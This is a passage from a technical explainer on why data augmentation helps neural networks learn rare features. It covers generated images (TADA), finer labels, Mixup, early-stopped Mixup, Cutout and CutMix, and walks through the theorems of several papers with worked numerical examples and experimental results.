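| Original photographs | 15 | 45 |
| Every photograph also mirrored, with altered noise | 150 | 45 |
| Five copies of each left-facing cow | 75 | 225 |
| Each left-facing cow and four generated versions | 75 | 45 |

Copying the rare examples leaves the ratio at one to three, however many copies there are. The network learns them sooner but still memorises them. Generated images change the ratio. With five versions of each cow, the feature occurs 75 times, almost the 77 it needed in the previous section to reach 1 at the same time as the noise.

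The model therefore doesn't explain why a single copy helps on real images. One possible reason is that image training usually includes random crops and flips, which would give the copy and the original somewhat different noise. Another is that some of the selected images contain features that also occur elsewhere in the data, so the copies help the network learn those features but aren't its only examples of them.

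Generated images help only if their own noise is not too strong. Under the theorem, the average push from this noise can be up to k + 1 times that of the original noise. At the start of training, the push grows with the fourth power of the noise length, so for k = 5 the new noise can be about 1.6 times as long as the old. The theorem also assumes that the generator preserves the feature exactly, and it covers only early training, before the network has fitted much of the data.

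Copies also make the gradient vary more between the random batches used in practice, because one batch may contain the same photograph twice. A further theorem bounds this variance, with an extra term for the copies. With 50,000 photographs, five copies of 30% of them and batches of 128, as in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, the extra term raises the bound by only about 0.3%. They measured lower variation with generated images than with copies. If the measured difference is larger than 0.3%, it must have some other cause.

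### What the generated images achieved

TADA makes a new version of a photograph by adding random noise to it and then using the diffusion model to remove the noise, with a prompt such as "a photo of a dog". The result keeps the layout and pose but changes details such as colour or texture. In one example, a bird keeps its position and shape while its neck changes colour.

The test errors for different values of k, all with ResNet-18, fit the theorem's account fairly well:

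| Images and kind of addition | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, copies | 4.79% | 5.01% | 5.04% | 4.98% |
| CIFAR-10, generated images | 4.57% | 4.52% | 4.45% | 4.42% |
| CIFAR-100, generated images | 21.13% | 21.27% | 20.26% | 20.00% |
| TinyImageNet, generated images | 32.90% | 30.88% | 30.64% | 31.28% |

With copies, k = 2 gives the lowest error. More copies undo most of the gain, though the error never rises above the 5.07% obtained with the original data. With generated images, the best k is 5 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4 for TinyImageNet. The differences on CIFAR-10 are small, since 0.1 percentage points is ten of the 10,000 test images.

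The largest gain Nguyen and colleagues report, 2.8 percentage points, was on TinyImageNet with SAM as the optimiser, where their method selected about 60% of the images to augment. Their summary pairs this gain with augmenting only 30 to 40% of the data, but those figures are for CIFAR-10 (30%) and CIFAR-100 (40%). They are also shares of the photographs selected, not of the images added. With k = 5, the method adds four generated images for each of 15,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, or 60,000 in total, which is more than the original training set. It saves computation by taking the four images from different stages of the generation process instead of generating each from scratch.

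On ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs, the method selected 65% of them. Generating new versions of the selected photographs raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 73.24% to 74.77%. Copying the same photographs gave 74.04%, and generating a new version of every photograph gave 73.72%. Training lasted only 16 epochs, so these figures may not carry over to longer training.

One group of experiments varied how far the generated image departed from the original. With k = 2 on CIFAR-10, the error was 4.94% after 10 denoising steps and 4.56% after 50. It then rose unevenly, to 4.91% after 70 steps, 4.83% after 80 and 4.99% after 100. After 10 steps the new image is almost a copy, and it helped no more than an exact copy did, as the theorem predicts. After 100 steps, the image may no longer contain the feature that made the original worth selecting. When Nguyen and colleagues started from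 pure noise instead of a photograph, the added images made the network worse than adding none.

The choice of examples also mattered. With k = 5, selecting examples by the clustering rule gave an error of 4.42%, against 4.77% for selecting those with the highest loss and 4.87% for selecting those the network misclassified. Adding versions of only the late-learned examples worked better than adding versions of every example, both with generated images and with ordinary alterations. With TrivialAugment, which applies a randomly chosen standard alteration to an image, the error was 4.26% when only the late-learned examples got an altered copy and 4.48% when every example did.

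This last result is harder to reconcile with the cow arithmetic. If every photograph gets k versions with fresh noise, a rare feature occurs k times as often and each noise vector still occurs only once. The same is true when only the rare photographs get extra versions, so the rare feature should gain just as much on the noise in both cases. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the advantage of selective augmentation to the network learning the features at a more even speed, which doesn't happen when every photograph is augmented. Distortions in the added images may also do some harm, with clear photographs gaining too little from extra versions to make up for it. The experiments don't show which explanation is right, because they measured test error and not whether the network had learned a particular feature.

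### Finer labels

Another approach changes the labels instead of the photographs. In *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?*, Hong, Cui and colleagues (2024) study networks that train first on one task (pretraining) and then on another, usually with less data. Networks often do better on a coarse task, such as telling cats from dogs, if their pretraining labels were finer, such as "poodle" and "Persian cat".

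Their model extends the patch model to two levels of labels, with two main classes each divided into many subclasses. A typical photograph of a poodle has several patches with a feature common to all dogs, about as many with a feature found only in poodles, and noise in the rest. All the features are perpendicular and equally strong, so the poodle feature differs from the dog feature only in being rarer. Hard examples, which appear only in the test data, lack the common feature. A close-up of fur, for instance, may show nothing that all dogs share. Hard examples also contain faint traces of misleading features and one patch of stronger noise.

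With the coarse labels "cat" and "dog", the common features are enough to classify all the training photographs. Theorem 5.1 shows that the network then gets almost all easy test examples right but keeps making errors on a fixed share of the hard ones, however long it trains, up to a polynomial number of steps. The proof requires a minimum number of subclasses so that each subclass feature is rare enough. With the fine labels, the error is close to zero on both easy and hard examples. To use the network trained on fine labels for the coarse task, Hong and colleagues take the subclass with the largest output and report its main class.

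Finer labels help because the network can't fit them with the common feature alone. That feature separates dogs from cats but not poodles from golden retrievers, so the loss derivative stays large until the network has also learned the subclass features. With coarse labels, the derivative shrinks as soon as the network has learned the common feature. The network can then miss the rare feature without memorising anything, because every training photograph of a poodle also contains the dog feature. This case is closer to Allen-Zhu and Li's car with wheels and headlights than to the left-facing cow.

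Relabelling does not add examples, however. If only 15 cows in the training set were black, labelling them "black cow" would still leave only 15. By the arithmetic of the cow example, noise with a squared length of 45 would still outgrow the feature, and the network would memorise the black cows under their new label. Finer labels help with features that the network fails to learn because it can predict the original labels without them, if enough examples contain those features.

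Hong and colleagues also pretrained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, on photographs from ImageNet21k. They took the labels from different levels of WordNet, a hierarchy of English words, so the number of classes varied while the photographs stayed the same. They then trained each network further on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet1k, where accuracy rose with the number of pretraining classes. This agrees with the theorem, but average accuracy doesn't show whether the gain came from hard images or from rare features. The theorem also assumes that the labels contain no errors and that each subclass has its own visible feature, which may not hold for the finest distinctions in WordNet.

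## Mixup: how mixing examples carries learning from common to rare features

Copying or regenerating the rare photographs requires a way to find them first. Mixup doesn't, because it treats all training examples alike. It takes two of them, (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), and trains the network on their weighted average:

x = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂ and y = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

Each label is a list of numbers, with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The mixing weight λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0.7, mixing a cow photograph with a horse photograph gives an image of a cow with a faint horse showing through, and a label that is 70% cow and 30% horse. Mixing two cow photographs gives a double image whose label is still 100% cow. In practice, people draw λ at random, often with every value equally likely.

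In *Mixup*, Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2018) found that mixing training examples improved the accuracy of the best networks of the time on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and that the networks memorised fewer wrong labels. They attribute this to Mixup favouring networks that behave linearly between training examples. As one image fades into the other, the network's output should move proportionally from the first label to the second.

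### Testing the linear explanation

If the gain came from mixing the labels in proportion to the images, both would need the same mixing weight. Zou and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by giving the labels a different mixing weight from the images. They trained two image networks, ResNet-18 and the older VGG16, without crops, flips or weight decay (which shrinks all of a network's weights a little at each step). The first image in each pair always had a mixing weight λ between 0.5 and 1.

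In one version, the label weight was 1.5 − λ, so a blend that was 90% cow photograph was labelled 60% cow, and one that was 60% cow photograph was labelled 90% cow. In another, the label weight was random and independent of λ. In a third, λ was always 0.7 and the label weight was always 0.8. All three did substantially better than standard training, and about as well as ordinary Mixup or better.

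Mixup therefore works even when the label shares don't exactly match the image weights. A looser version of the linear explanation could still be true, because the image with the larger weight always had the larger share of the label too.

### Four kinds of pair

Zou and colleagues' alternative explanation starts with which photographs Mixup combines. At every step, their analysis uses all n² ordered pairs of training examples, giving the first example in each pair a fixed weight λ between 0.5 and 1 and the second a weight of 1 − λ. In the worked example, the 300 photographs, 270 with a common feature and 30 with a rare one, form 90,000 pairs.

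| Pair | Size in the proof | Worked example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two common features | n² | 72,900 | 81% |
| Common and rare, same class | ρn² | 8,100 | 9% |
| Common and rare, different classes | ρn² | 8,100 | 9% |
| Two rare features | ρ²n² | 900 | 1% |

Here ρ is again the fraction of examples with a rare feature, and the sizes in the proof leave out constant factors. Pairs of rare examples are too few to matter much. The useful pairs combine a common and a rare example of the same class, such as a right-facing and a left-facing cow.

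### How the common feature pulls up the rare one

Mixup averages the photographs patch by patch. In the worked example, each photograph has five patches and its feature is in a random one, so two photographs have their features in the same patch a fifth of the time. When this happens with a right-facing cow and a left-facing cow, the shared patch of the blend contains λv + (1 − λ)v′, where v is the common feature and v′ the rare one.

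A step of gradient descent adds a multiple of this patch to each cow filter w. The patch's contribution to w · v′ is

(2η/n²) · ℓ · (1 − λ) · [λ(w · v) + (1 − λ)(w · v′)]

For Mixup, the loss derivative ℓ is the share of "cow" in the label minus the network's probability of "cow". For a blend of two cows, ℓ starts at 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

In standard training, w · v′ starts out tiny and grows only in proportion to its own size. Mixup adds the term λ(w · v) in the brackets, so once a filter has learned right-facing cows, these blends also push it towards left-facing cows, however little of v′ it contains so far. The push is proportional to λ(1 − λ), which is 0.25 for an equal blend, 0.09 at λ = 0.9, and zero without mixing.

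Blends of a cow and a horse could spoil this, because blending in right-facing horses might make the horse filters respond to left-facing cows in the same way. At the start of training, however, the effects of blending each pair in its two orders cancel. If the horse has weight 0.7 in one blend and 0.3 in the other, its share of the label is 0.2 above the network's probability of 0.5 in the first and 0.2 below it in the second. The product λ(1 − λ) is the same in both, so the pushes on the horse filters are equal and opposite.

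Proposition 5.4 combines all these effects in one formula. For any feature or noise vector a, a step changes w · a by an amount proportional to

Σ_b γ(b, a) · (w · b)

where b runs over all the features and noise vectors. The coefficient γ(b, a) measures how strongly a filter's response to b affects its learning of a. To calculate it, multiply ℓ by the amount of b in a patch and by the inner product of the patch with a, add up over the patches, and average over all pairs. In standard training, the coefficients for two different vectors are close to zero, so each feature grows on its own.

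Lemma 5.5 gives the sizes of the main coefficients while all the network's outputs are still below a small threshold ζ. The table lists these sizes without constant factors, next to the corresponding rates in the worked example for λ = 0.7. P is the number of patches.

| Effect | Lemma 5.5 | Worked example, per step |
|---|---|---|
| Right-facing cow on itself, in cow filters | 1 | 0.18η |
| One cow photograph's noise on itself, in cow filters | squared noise length / n | 0.056η |
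| Right-facing cow on left-facing cow, in cow filters | ρ/P | 0.0019η |
| Right-facing horse on left-facing cow, in horse filters | at most ζρ/P | 0 at the start |

In standard training, the common feature grew by 0.45η per step and the noise by 0.15η. Mixup slows both to roughly two fifths of these rates, because each photograph has only partial weight and is often mixed with one from the other class. It slows the part of the rare feature's growth that comes from the rare feature itself by about the same factor. The competition between the rare feature and the noise would therefore end as it does in standard training if the common feature had no influence on it.

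The common feature also strengthens the response to noise. A blend can place v on top of another cow photograph's noise vector ξ, and the same arithmetic gives a push on w · ξ of 0.0057η times w · v. This is three times the push on the rare feature, the same ratio of 45 to 15 as in standard training. Mixup helps even though the network still memorises noise, because a new photograph of a left-facing cow contains none of that noise. The rare feature only has to outweigh the faint traces of common features in the new photograph.

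### Why a small amount of learning is enough

Lemma 5.6 concerns the step when the network's largest output first reaches ζ/2, after about 1/η steps, up to logarithmic factors. By then, the largest inner product of a cow filter with the common feature v is at least about √ζ, and the largest with the rare feature v′ is at least about ρ√ζ. The network has learned the rare feature only ρ times as well as the common one.

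With 10,000 training examples and no constant factors, ρ is 0.001 and the traces have strength α = 0.0001. The lemma allows values of ζ between roughly 0.01 and 0.1. If ζ = 0.04, the inner product is 0.2 for the common feature and 0.0002 for the rare one.

Suppose a new photograph shows a left-facing cow and contains a trace of a right-facing horse. The cow filters respond to the rare feature, which adds 0.0002² = 4 × 10⁻⁸ to the cow output. The horse filters have learned right-facing horses to the same level of 0.2, but the trace is faint and adds only (0.0001 × 0.2)² = 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ to the horse output. The cow output is a hundred times larger, so the network classifies the photograph correctly. After standard training, the trace added about 10⁻⁸ and the rare feature less than 10⁻²⁴.

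In general, the rare feature outweighs the trace if ρ is larger than α, which the proof's assumptions ensure for large training sets.

The horse filters must also not respond much to v′ itself. As printed, Lemma 5.6 bounds their inner product with v′ only by ζ^(3/2), or 0.008, which is forty times the cow filters' 0.0002. The coefficients in Lemma 5.5 suggest a bound of ρζ^(3/2), or 0.000008, and the argument works only with this smaller bound.

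### What the theorem covers

Theorem 4.2 shows that, with high probability, the error of the Mixup-trained network on new data falls below 1/n^c for any fixed power c at some step within the first 1/η steps, again up to logarithmic factors. The corresponding theorem for standard training covers every step in that period. Mixup's guarantee is weaker in form because it ensures low error only at some step, not necessarily the last.

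The proof also assumes a fixed mixing weight λ and uses all n² pairs at every step. Zou and colleagues note that if the weights were random, the coefficients would become averages over λ.

The theory also allows different weights for images and labels, as the formula for the rare feature shows. A blend of two cows is labelled 100% cow whatever the label weight, so the push from v to v′ stays the same. For a cow and a horse, the effects of the two orders still cancel. This explanation fits the CIFAR-10 results much better than the linear one does.

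The derivatives cancel only when there are two classes. With ten, an untrained network gives each class a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.5. At λ = 0.7, the horse output's derivatives for the two orders of a horse-cow blend are 0.6 and 0.2, so they add instead of cancelling. For blends of two cows, the cow output's derivative is 0.9 in both orders. Mixup would therefore push the horse filters towards left-facing cows a little under half as strongly as it pushes the cow filters. The correct class should still have the highest output, but the theorem doesn't cover this case.

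### Whether the benefit comes early

Since Lemma 5.6 applies to the start of training, Zou and colleagues concluded that most of Mixup's benefit for rare features comes early. They proposed *early-stopped Mixup*, which switches to standard training after a certain number of steps. After the switch, the network keeps what it has learned of the rare feature, because standard training never pushes w · v′ back down (Fact 5.7).

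The error on new data may not stay low, because the network goes on to learn the common features fully after the switch. In the example with 10,000 photographs, the inner product with the common horse feature might rise from 0.2 to 1, which would increase the trace's contribution from 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁸. The rare feature's contribution of 4 × 10⁻⁸ would then be four times as large, down from a hundred times.

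In their experiment on artificial data, the rare feature became much stronger with Mixup than with standard training. Stopping Mixup at step 10,000 of 20,000 did not weaken the rare feature, and it strengthened the common one. This agrees with Fact 5.7, but step 10,000 is late by the theorem's standards. At the rates in the table, the common feature takes only about 500 steps to reach an inner product of 1. By then, the blends have added about 0.01 to w · v′, no more than its starting value. w · v′ would need to be about 0.07 to outweigh two patches with traces of strength 0.05.

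So the early push is too weak to explain most of the difference in this experiment, and the main cause must come later in training. Mixup probably helps by keeping the gradient from vanishing. With λ = 0.7, the network should give a blend of a right-facing cow and a right-facing horse a probability of only 0.7 for the class with the larger weight. This limits each filter's inner product with the common feature to about 0.46. The network then gives a blend of two right-facing cows a probability of only about 0.77 for "cow", although the label is 100% cow, so the derivative stays at about 0.23 instead of falling to zero.

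If it stays at a similar level for blends of a right-facing and a left-facing cow, these blends keep pushing the filters towards v′. By this rough arithmetic, w · v′ gains about 0.2 in 10,000 steps, which is close to half the size of the common feature and far more than necessary. In standard training, the push ends once the network has memorised the 15 left-facing cows. The proof covers only the early push, so the experiment supports more strongly the claim that Mixup teaches the network rare features than the claim that this happens early.

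### Early stopping on CIFAR-10

Zou and colleagues also stopped Mixup after 50, 125 or 150 of 200 "iterations" on CIFAR-10 and compared the results with standard training and with Mixup used throughout. These iterations are almost certainly epochs, because even with 250 images per batch, 200 gradient steps would cover the 50,000 training images only once. The learning rate also fell tenfold at 100 and again at 150, which would suit a run of 200 epochs.

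With ResNet-18 and no other augmentation, the training loss on the original images dropped to almost zero soon after Mixup stopped. This close fit didn't reduce accuracy on new images, and stopping Mixup at epoch 125 gave substantially higher accuracy than using it to the end.

They then added random crops, flips and weight decay, and tested two relatively simple networks, LeNet and VGG16, and two with more capacity, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34. Stopping Mixup at 150 beat full Mixup on all four, most clearly on LeNet and VGG16. Stopping at 50 still gave a substantial gain over standard training on LeNet, VGG16 and ResNet-18.

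The gain from only 50 epochs of Mixup is the best evidence that some of the benefit comes early. The better results from stopping at 125 or 150 show only that Mixup isn't needed to the end. Both of those stopping points come after the first cut in the learning rate, so the network had already settled to some extent.

None of the CIFAR-10 experiments measured whether the network had learned rare features, and mixup could improve average accuracy for other reasons. *Provable Benefit of Mixup for Finding Optimal Decision Boundaries* (Oh and Yun, 2023) proves that, for linear models and data without rare features, mixup can greatly reduce the number of examples needed to find the best boundary between two classes.

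### Long training with Mixup

Training with Mixup for too long can also make a network worse. In *Over-Training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for up to 1,600 epochs without crops or flips. Accuracy on new images did not fall with standard training, but with Mixup it began to fall after about 200 epochs and kept falling even as the training loss went down. They found the same pattern with ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100. With crops and flips, the decline came much later, which they showed by training on a tenth of the images for up to 7,000 epochs.

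Liu and colleagues argue that Mixup creates wrong labels. A blend of a dog and a horse might look more like a cow than like either, but its label includes only dog and horse. They proved that some labels must be wrong in this way unless the true class probabilities change linearly from one example to the other. Networks tend to learn the correct patterns in their data first and fit the wrong labels later, so Mixup would help at first and do harm after long training.

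To show how this could cause a decline, they analysed a simpler problem in which a model predicts a number and learns only the weights on a fixed set of features. In the simplest case, their upper bound on the error has two parts. The first reflects the correct pattern and shrinks in proportion to e^(−2s), where s is the training time multiplied by the learning speed. The second reflects the wrong labels and grows in proportion to (1 − e^(−s))².

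At s = 0.1, the shrinking part is at 82% of its starting value and the growing part has reached 1% of its final value. At s = 1, they are at 14% and 40%. Early training therefore removes much of the error while adding little. A rising bound doesn't prove that the error rises too, and classification may behave differently, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. But the shape of the bound agrees with their measurements.

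This gives a second reason to stop Mixup early, unrelated to rare features. The improvement from early stopping on CIFAR-10 fits both explanations. However, the run by Zou and colleagues without augmentation ended at about the point where the decline in the longer runs began, so wrong labels may not be the only reason stopping at 125 worked better.

### When both features are common

Mixup can also help a network learn two features that are equally common. This is closer to the case that Allen-Zhu and Li studied, in which a network learns a car's wheels but not its headlights. *Provably Learning Diverse Features in Multi-View Data with Midpoint Mixup* (Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues, 2022) analyses a version that always uses λ = 1/2.

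In the simplest model, every example of a class is β times one feature plus (1 − β) times the other, where β is a random number between 0.1 and 0.9. If the class is cars, the wheels are prominent in some photographs and the headlights in others. A linear classifier that responds to the wheels with strength a and to the headlights with strength b outputs βa + (1 − β)b for a car. Standard training can make the loss arbitrarily low by increasing a alone, because every car shows at least a tenth of the wheel feature.

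With Midpoint Mixup, the label of a blend of a car and a horse is half car and half horse. To match this label for every such pair, the classifier has to respond equally strongly to every car and every horse. Its output for a car therefore can't depend on β, which requires a = b. Lemma 3.2 proves that a linear classifier reaches the lowest possible loss only if it responds equally to both features of every class. With other mixing weights, equal responses don't reach the lowest possible loss, but Chidambaram and colleagues still expect the best available classifier to learn both features about equally.

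The gradients differ in the same way. Suppose there are k classes and the network's response to one feature exceeds its response to the other by C log k. The gradient for the weaker feature is then at least about 1/k² with Midpoint Mixup, whereas with standard training it is at most about 1/k^(0.1C − 1). For ten classes and a lead of 115 (C = 50), these bounds are 1/100 with Midpoint Mixup and 1/10,000 with standard training, ignoring constants.

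Such a large lead doesn't normally develop when a linear model learns this simple data. It does in the paper's main result, where a two-layer convolutional network learns from patches with feature noise. With standard training, the network can end up learning only one of the two features for almost every class, while with Midpoint Mixup it learns both for every class.

The linear model's data contains no random noise, so memorising examples can't cause the network to miss a feature. The linear model also relies on blends of different classes, which force the two responses to be equal, whereas in the proof by Zou and colleagues, blends of the same class help the network learn the rare feature. Both accounts could be true of real networks, but evidence for one doesn't support the other.

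### When Mixup favours the wrong feature

Training a network to give constant outputs can also discourage it from using a helpful feature. *For Better or For Worse?* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2024) compares Mixup with *label smoothing*, which leaves the images alone and changes a label of 100% cow to, say, 95% cow. Both methods penalise the network for being too confident as well as for not being confident enough. The network does best when it gives the same output for every example of a class, so training favours features that vary little within the class.

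They proved this for linear classifiers with two classes. One group of input numbers, such as those for a fixed background, varies little within a class, and another, such as those for the animal, varies more. As the variation in the background shrinks to zero, so does the weight that the best Mixup classifier gives to the animal. This holds for any symmetric choice of mixing weights that involves some mixing, and label smoothing has the same effect. Standard training with weight decay instead puts at least half of the classifier's squared weight on the animal if the animal separates the classes better than the background does.

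The result is weaker for non-linear networks. The Mixup loss exceeds its minimum by at least a constant times the variance of the output across blends of the same two classes with the same mixing weight. A network that reaches the minimum must therefore give the same output for all such blends, but the theorem doesn't establish which feature it will use to do so.

Chidambaram and Ge tested the linear case on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and cars. They replaced the red value of the top-left pixel with 0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other, and left the test images unchanged. With Mixup, the classifier relied on this pixel, so test error was high at all 20 settings they tried. Label smoothing was no better. Weight decay gave a much lower error at every setting above zero, because using such a small signal requires a large weight, which weight decay penalises.

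They found the same pattern with a two-layer network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each digit had its own very dark background colour in training, and the colours were swapped among the digits in the test images. The colours had to be dark for weight decay to succeed, because the network could easily have used a bright background even with small weights.

One of the 20 Mixup settings was zero, which means no mixing, and the error was high there too. These experiments therefore show that weight decay can protect a network from such a shortcut but Mixup doesn't. They don't show that Mixup makes the problem much worse than standard training does. In the earlier experiments with Midpoint Mixup, Chidambaram and colleagues also added artificial features to the training images, and both Midpoint and ordinary Mixup did better than standard training on unmodified test images.

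The difference probably depends on whether one feature alone can make the output constant. Every cow photograph in the worked example contains either v or v′, at full strength. The output is the same for all cows only if the network responds equally to both, so the preference for constant outputs favours learning the rare feature. Chidambaram and Ge likewise see no contradiction with the results of Zou and colleagues, in whose data the common and rare features don't vary within a class while the noise does. But if all the cows stood on identical grass and none of the horses did, the grass alone could make the output constant. Mixup would then do little to make the network learn what a cow looks like from either side.

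## Cutout and CutMix: removing and exchanging patches

Mixup blends the whole of one photograph with the whole of another, whereas Cutout and CutMix change only part of a photograph. Cutout, which DeVries and Taylor introduced in 2017, blanks out a rectangle at a random position and leaves the label alone. On CIFAR-10, for example, they blanked out squares of 16 by 16 pixels, a quarter of the image. CutMix, which Yun and colleagues introduced in 2019, fills the rectangle with the same area of another photograph and mixes the labels. *The Impact of CutMix on Reliability and Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) gives the formula as

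x = M ⊙ x_A + (1 − M) ⊙ x_B and y = λy_A + (1 − λ)y_B

The mask M is 1 for pixels from photograph A and 0 for pixels from B, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and λ is A's share of the area. If a piece of a horse photograph covers 30% of a cow photograph, the label becomes 70% cow and 30% horse, even if the piece shows only grass.

In a version of the patch model, Oh and Yun proved that Cutout lets a network learn some features that are too rare for standard training, and that CutMix lets it learn even rarer ones.

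### Five learning speeds

Each class in this model has several features, which are vectors of length one, and each example contains one of them in one of its patches. Suppose most cows face right, a few face left, and even fewer face the camera. Oh and Yun call such features *common*, *rare* and *extremely rare*. Another patch contains strong *dominant noise*, such as a red tractor, and a faint common feature from either class, with strength α. The remaining patches contain weaker *background noise*, such as the exact pattern of the clouds.

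The network has one filter for cows and one for horses. Its output is the cow filter's total response to all the patches minus the horse filter's. The activation function is the smoothed leaky ReLU mentioned earlier, with slope 1 above zero and a smaller slope β below it.

Cutout removes C of the P patches at random, where C is less than half of P. CutMix picks a number from 0 to P, then takes that many random patches from one example and the rest from another. Every patch keeps its position.

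As before, how fast the network learns a feature depends on how many examples contain it, and how fast it learns a noise vector depends on the vector's squared length. The proof assumes five clearly different speeds. The table shows them for the paper's suggested parameters, with d = 10^20 numbers per patch and ignoring constant factors.

| From fastest to slowest | Number of examples or squared length |
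|---|---|
| Common features | 100,000,000 |
| Dominant noise | 63,000,000 |
| Rare features | 1,000,000 |
| Background noise | 100,000 |
| Extremely rare features | 13,000 |

So a feature can count as extremely rare even though it occurs in thousands of examples. The top two speeds are still close at this size, because with these parameters their ratio is d^0.01, which reaches ten only at d = 10^100.

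### What the three theorems state

All three theorems hold with high probability when d is large enough. By Theorem 3.1, a network in standard training fits all the training data but has an error on new data of half the combined frequency of the rare and extremely rare features. By Theorem 3.2, the error with Cutout is half the frequency of the extremely rare features alone. By Theorem 3.3, the error with CutMix is close to zero. If the three kinds of feature have frequencies of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, the theorems give these accuracies:

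| Training | Common | Rare | Extremely rare | All new examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | nearly 100% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Cutout | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 50% | 97.5% |
| CutMix | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The network gets half of the unlearned cases right because the trace of a common feature determines its answer, as in Zou and colleagues' model. The results for standard training and Cutout hold at every step from some point until the number of steps reaches a polynomial in d divided by the step size. The CutMix result holds only at some step within that period.

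### How Cutout rescues rare features

In standard training, the network memorises the tractor in a photograph of a left-facing cow, and the gradient towards learning the left-facing feature then shrinks. With Cutout, some copies of the photograph keep the cow but lose the tractor. If Cutout removes C = 2 of P = 8 patches, this happens in C(P − C)/(P(P − 1)) = 12/56 of the copies, or about 21%.

A memorised tractor doesn't help the network classify those copies, so their loss derivatives stay large. The copies contain only the cow and background noise such as clouds, and the network learns the left-facing feature faster than it memorises the clouds.

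For a cow facing the camera, the network memorises the clouds instead of learning the feature. Removing two patches leaves at least four of the six background patches, and because C is less than half of P, Cutout can never remove them all. Once the network has memorised the remaining patches, the training signal for the feature fades again.

Removing three patches instead of two raises the share of copies that keep the cow and lose the tractor from 21% to 27%, but it also raises the share that lose the cow from 25% to 37.5%. Those copies are still labelled "cow", and the network can fit them only by using noise. Theorem 3.2 shows that it classifies them correctly too, so it memorises noise even in photographs of right-facing cows. Oh and Yun point out that DeVries and Taylor saw a similar trade-off in practice. The theorem doesn't help with choosing C, since it gives the same error for every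 value it allows.

### Why longer training does not help

Running standard training for longer doesn't teach the network the rare features, and Oh and Yun proved that training longer with Cutout doesn't teach it the extremely rare ones.

The growth rates explain most of this. The left-facing feature and the tractors again share a fading push. With the numbers in the first table and a slope of 1, the feature therefore gains about 0.016 for every 1 that each tractor gains. Lemma C.1 shows that a noise vector's contribution to the output grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of steps.

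Training for a thousand times as long therefore adds only about 7 to the network's margin on a training example, of which roughly 0.1 comes from the rare feature. The common feature gains about 4 on its own examples. With these parameters α is about 0.4, so the trace in a new photograph gains about 1.7. The rare feature falls further behind the trace, and the network's answer is still right only about half the time.

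The formal proof compares the trained network with an imaginary one that has memorised the tractors even more thoroughly. Each training step reduces the squared distance between the two networks by at least about the step size times the current loss on the left-facing cows. Over all later steps, these losses therefore sum to at most about the initial squared distance divided by the step size.

That distance is small because the noise vectors are long, so a slight change in the weights changes the inner product a lot. Up to logarithmic factors, the squared distance is the number of left-facing cows divided by the squared length of the dominant noise. The loss is at least as large as its derivative, so the same bound limits the total push on the left-facing feature.

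For Cutout, the imaginary network has memorised the background noise instead.

### Why every patch counts equally with CutMix

This approach doesn't work for CutMix, because a filter's inner products can rise and then fall when labels are mixed. Oh and Yun instead describe the network by the contribution of each patch, which is the cow filter's response to it minus the horse filter's. The output is the sum of these contributions. The loss is convex in the contributions, with a single lowest point, even though it may have many valleys as a function of the weights.

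At that point, every patch of every cow photograph contributes the same positive amount, and every patch of every horse photograph contributes the same negative amount.

The labels cause this, because a blend with five cow patches and three horse patches is labelled 5/8 cow whichever five patches it contains. A network that relied only on the patch with the cow's head would be overconfident about blends that include the head and underconfident about blends that don't. When all patches contribute equally, the output depends only on how many come from the cow photograph, as the label does.

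A condition in the proof determines the amount, which is about 0.46 per patch for eight patches and equal numbers of cows and horses. A complete training photograph of a cow then has an output of 3.7, or a probability of about 98% for "cow". The calculation doesn't depend on how common a feature is or how strong the noise is, so a cow facing the camera contributes as much as one facing right.

The noise patches also contribute 0.46 each, so seven eighths of the output for a training photograph comes from memorised noise. In a new photograph the noise is different and contributes almost nothing. The cow patch alone gives a probability of about 61%. The prediction is much less confident but still correct, because a trace of a horse subtracts only about α times 0.46. With CutMix, the network still memorises noise, but it can no longer do so instead of learning the feature. Oh and Yun warn that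 the memorised noise may be harmful on real images.

The proof must also show that gradient descent gets close to the lowest point, even though it changes the contributions only through the weights. The weights can change each contribution separately because the activation function always has a slope of at least β and the patches are nearly independent. So if the gradient with respect to the weights is almost zero, the gradient with respect to the contributions is too, which happens only near the lowest point. Gradient descent gets there within a polynomial number of steps, but the theorem doesn't give the polynomial's degree, so it doesn't establish that CutMix is fast.

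The labels that make this work are also a weakness of CutMix, because a mixed image can get a wrong label. *OA-CutMix* (2026) aims to correct these labels. It also notes that CutMix is still routinely used and often outperforms more complicated methods. In the patch model, basing labels on the visible animal instead of the area would put less pressure on the network to memorise noise, but Oh and Yun's proof would no longer apply.

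### Whether the benefit comes late

In Zou and colleagues' proof, Mixup's benefit comes early in training. Oh and Yun conclude that CutMix's benefit comes late, especially for extremely rare features, because it depends on training getting close to the lowest point of the loss. In their experiment on artificial data, the common feature's contribution also went up and down during training with CutMix, which they take as a sign that the two methods work differently.

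The two proofs differ in this way, but Mixup and CutMix may have more in common in practice, since both mix labels. By the previous section's arithmetic, most of Mixup's effect in Zou and colleagues' experiment also came after the early phase, because mixed labels kept the network from becoming too confident.

### The experiment on artificial data

Oh and Yun trained their network on 300 examples, each with three patches of 2,000 numbers. The features had frequencies of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. The dominant noise had a standard deviation of 0.25 and the background noise had one of 0.15, while the traces had a strength of 0.005. Cutout removed one patch. Every step used all the examples and, for Cutout and CutMix, all possible altered versions of them.

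The results matched the theory. Standard training learned only the common features, Cutout also learned the rare ones, and CutMix learned all three kinds almost equally well. Larger networks with ten filters per class showed the same pattern, both with this activation function and with a smoothed ReLU, which is flat below zero.

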